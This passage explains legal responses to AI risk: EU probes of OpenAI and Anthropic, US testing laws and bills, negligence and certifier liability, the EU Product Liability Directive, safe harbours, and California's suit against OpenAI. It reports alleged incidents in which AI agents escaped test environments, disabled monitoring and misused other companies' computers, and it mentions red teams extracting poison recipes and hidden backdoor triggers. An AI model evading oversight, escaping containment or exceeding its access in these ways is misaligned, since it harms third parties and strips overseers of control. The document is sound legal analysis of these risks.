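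The first big case may concern the summer's escapes from test environments. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January. The Commission says only that it has requested information and is assessing the replies.

The main dispute is whether the Act applies, because it exempts research activities and the models were under test. In *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Constantin (2026) reported in October that lawyers were contesting the Act's reach. According to Bloomberg's sources, the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That argument would be stronger if the companies had already been selling versions of the same models in the EU. The answer depends on how a court reads the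 exemption, so further tests of the models could not settle it.

### Testing and disclosure in the United States

No federal law requires an AI company to get a frontier model approved before release. The June 2026 executive order on AI innovation and security, EO 14409, set up voluntary testing instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how it works. National security agencies develop classified benchmarks for advanced cyber abilities, and the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The government asks participating developers for up to 30 days' access to those models before their first release to selected "trusted partners".

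The Federation objects that the NSA Director both sets the standard and judges whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that government-funded research centres assess the standards and that federal agencies make the final decision. This would take longer, but these centres don't depend on AI developers for money and already have staff who can handle secrets. Under the present arrangement, developers have little to contest in court because they can decline to take part. The public can't tell what a model's result means.

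California's SB 53 makes companies' safety promises enforceable. A large frontier developer has to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report on new models before releasing them, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. If a company promises in its framework to have experts red-team for chemical weapons before each major release, and then skips it, the state can sue for up to $1 million per violation. The state doesn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. A company could protect itself by promising very little, so the level of detail in these frameworks matters. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* lists it among the choices California faces in applying the law. New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws.

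Congress is considering stronger measures. In September, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) described growing support for independent assessment among policymakers and industry, but warned that there was little agreement on the key risks and that reliable evaluations were still very hard to build. By early December, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), there were three major federal proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

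| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Who decides | On what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EO 14409 | In force, but voluntary | The NSA Director decides which models the request for early access covers | Classified tests of cyber abilities |
| SB 53 | State law | The company decides on release, and a court decides on penalties | The company's framework, its reports and what it actually did |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | The new regulator could block a model | Evaluations, but without binding federal safety standards |
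| MONITOR Act | Bill | The new regulator would have to approve an advanced model before release | Evaluations before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | The new regulator could block a model or require limits on how fast abilities grow | Evaluations, including by government evaluators inside companies |

The MONITOR Act would make the most difference when tests are inconclusive, because a model would stay unreleased until the regulator approved it. If a regulator can only block models, a company will usually release its model after an inconclusive result. The lack of binding standards in the FRONTIER Act could also make a decision to block a model harder to defend in court. American courts can overturn agency decisions they find arbitrary, and a company would argue that nobody had told it what result it needed.

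### Why following a standard doesn't settle a negligence claim

After an injury, a company will usually point out that it followed industry practice. American courts treat this as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. The classic case is *The T.J. Hooper*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1932. Two coal barges had sunk in a gale off New Jersey while under tow. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their crews missed the storm warnings that led other tugs to take shelter. At the time, most tug owners did not supply radios. Judge Learned Hand held the tug owner liable anyway, writing that "courts must in the end say what is required", because a whole industry may be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

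Courts generally take the same approach to safety standards and regulations. Breaking one is often strong evidence against a company, but meeting one doesn't rule out the argument that the company should have done more. This makes sense if standards are minimum requirements that may be outdated or, like the one for the coffee pot's cord, incomplete.

In a later case about a barge, Hand wrote reasonable care as a formula. A company is negligent if it leaves out a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

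B < P × L

Suppose the chat assistant's company could require a verified phone number for every account at a cost of $500,000 a year, and that this would reduce the annual chance of a poisoning that causes $20 million of harm from 5% to 1%. The precaution would lower the expected annual loss by 4% of $20 million, or $800,000. This is more than it costs, so under the formula the company must take it. The company couldn't rebut this argument with the certificate, which doesn't mention phone numbers.

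Juries rarely calculate like this, and nobody could measure the 5% with much confidence. In a negligence case, the certificate would help the company show that it took one risk seriously and had somebody independent measure it, but the rest of the certifier's file could help the claimant. If the company knew that a red team had got most of a recipe, and that six engineers could switch off the output filter, it would have to explain why it released the assistant without dealing with either.

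### When people sue the certifier

A certifier can also be sued. For years, the French company Poly Implant Prothèse filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Its notified body, the German firm TÜV Rheinland, had approved its quality system. The manufacturer went bankrupt after French authorities took the implants off the market in 2010, and many women who had received the implants sued TÜV Rheinland.

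One German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that TÜV Rheinland could have discovered the fraud by looking at the manufacturer's invoices and delivery notes. TÜV Rheinland had made eight announced visits in ten years. In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise inspections, test the implants or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, it had to take all necessary steps to check. The court also held that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, and left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

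National courts then reached different results. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim in 2017, but accepted in another case in 2020 that a notified body could in principle be liable to patients. In 2021, more than ten years after the implants came off the market, a Paris appeals court found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

Under the Court of Justice's distinction, a certifier hired only to check quality procedures might not have to test the chat assistant at all. But once the certifier learned that a red team had got most of a recipe from the assistant, renewing the certificate without investigating would be risky. A narrow certificate also gives the certifier some protection, since a buyer who relies on it for something it expressly excludes will have a weak claim.

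Liability gives certifiers a reason to be careful, which matters when the company they assess pays them. But it could also make certification too expensive. A firm that earns $500,000 from an audit may not accept the risk of a $100 million claim unless it can get insurance. The AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless a government takes on the liability, but insurers will find it hard to price a risk with so little history.

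### The new EU Product Liability Directive

In the EU, an injured person may not have to prove that anyone was careless. A new Product Liability Directive, which applies through the national laws that implement it, covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer is liable if a defect causes death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to private property or data, even if the injured person isn't a customer.

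A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. The court considers foreseeable uses, safety requirements and the product's ability to learn new behaviour after release. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the connection between them, but the Directive makes this easier in several ways:

- If the claimant has a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
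- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. There is no matching presumption that a product is safe because it met a standard. Failing the AI Act's requirements therefore makes a claimant's case against the company much easier, while meeting them gives the company only some evidence in its favour.

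The company can escape liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries may limit this defence. The company would have to show more than that the certifier's 2,995 requests missed the problem. If the assistant gave out recipes after long conversations about chemistry homework, the claimant could argue that another tester would have tried such a conversation. The defence would be more plausible for a trigger hidden by cryptography, which no realistic amount of testing could find.

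It is less clear whether a dangerous answer counts as a defect in the product. The Directive covers software but not information as such. Under the previous directive, the Court of Justice held in 2021 that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The chat assistant's company could argue that a recipe is information, like that column. The claimant could reply that the defect was in the software, because the assistant generated the answer and its filter failed to block it. The claimant's argument seems better, but no court has yet applied the new Directive to a case like this.

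### Legal protection for certified developers

Some proposals would give certificates more legal weight by offering developers of certified models a safe harbour, which is protection from certain legal claims. Early versions of California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some injury claims. The RISE Act, a federal bill from the same year, would have offered a safe harbour to developers who published documents about their models, without requiring certification.

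Supporters argue that a safe harbour would give developers a strong reason to accept outside assessment while it remains voluntary. It would also tell them in advance what the law expects, instead of leaving a jury to decide with hindsight after an accident. Private certifiers could update their requirements faster than a legislature can. Ohio set a precedent in 2018 by giving companies that follow recognised cybersecurity frameworks a defence against some data breach claims.

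The main argument against a safe harbour is that a certificate proves too little to justify taking away a victim's claim. The chat assistant's certificate would permit nearly 1,000 usable answers in a million requests, and somebody poisoned with the help of one would be just as badly injured even if the certificate was accurate. A safe harbour can also weaken the incentive to do better than the standard. In the phone-number example, a company that faces lawsuits can avoid $800,000 in expected damages by spending $500,000, but a company with complete immunity saves money by spending nothing. A safe harbour would also give developers another reason to pick lenient certifiers.

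American medical device law suggests a way to decide how much protection from liability to give. In 2008, the Supreme Court held that the federal regulator's full approval of a device, which took an average of 1,200 hours of review, blocks many injury claims under state law. The court had earlier allowed such claims for a device cleared through a lighter procedure averaging 20 hours. Protection therefore depended on whether the government had actually examined the device's safety.

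By that measure, few AI assessments today would justify immunity. A weaker protection is easier to defend. A court could presume that a certified developer took reasonable care over the risk the certifier tested, and let the claimant rebut this. The presumption should lapse if the developer changed the system, misled the certifier or ignored a later warning. This would still reward the chat assistant's company for getting its 12 chemicals tested, but wouldn't protect it against claims about any other chemical.

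The SAFE AI Act, by contrast, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer. An AI company whose agents broke into another firm's computers could then owe damages even if the agents had passed every evaluation.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance, a long-established basis for suing somebody whose conduct endangers or obstructs the public. It makes these allegations, which no court has yet ruled on:

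- OpenAI tested models that it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, so the attack was foreseeable.
- In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other companies' resources.
- It misled the public about its safeguards and failed to follow its own internal policies.
- It has admitted to the attorney general's office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.
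- It obstructed the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. It also said it had published technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

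OpenAI's reply resembles the tug owner's. If other laboratories test their agents in the same way, that is some evidence that OpenAI behaved reasonably, but *The T.J. Hooper* shows why it might not be enough. California isn't suing for negligence, so the court will have to apply different tests. For public nuisance, it must consider whether OpenAI's conduct interferes substantially and unreasonably with the rights of the public. OpenAI can argue that the known attacks affected particular organisations and that wider harm is speculative. The state can argue that the danger extends to anyone with a computer on the internet, and that a court can stop a nuisance before the worst harm occurs.

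The claim about misleading statements requires different evidence. The state would compare what OpenAI told the public about isolation and monitoring with records of what its staff did. The incident logs, internal policies and staff messages that auditors ask for could be decisive, but safety benchmark results would hardly matter.

The complaint also shows why a company might hesitate to publish bad news. Boone reports that Bonta cites both OpenAI's own disclosure that agents had disabled monitoring and its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. If honest reports mainly lead to lawsuits, companies may write fewer of them. But a company that hides incidents risks being accused of obstruction, as OpenAI now is, and SB 53 requires some reports. Courts and regulators could reduce this reluctance by lowering penalties for companies that disclose promptly.

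If California wins, the judge will have to turn "adequate safeguards" into an order that OpenAI can follow. The order might require a certain kind of isolation for test environments, monitoring that agents can't switch off, or an outside assessor who reports to the court. Each side would bring experts to argue about what is technically feasible, and the judge would have to choose between them.
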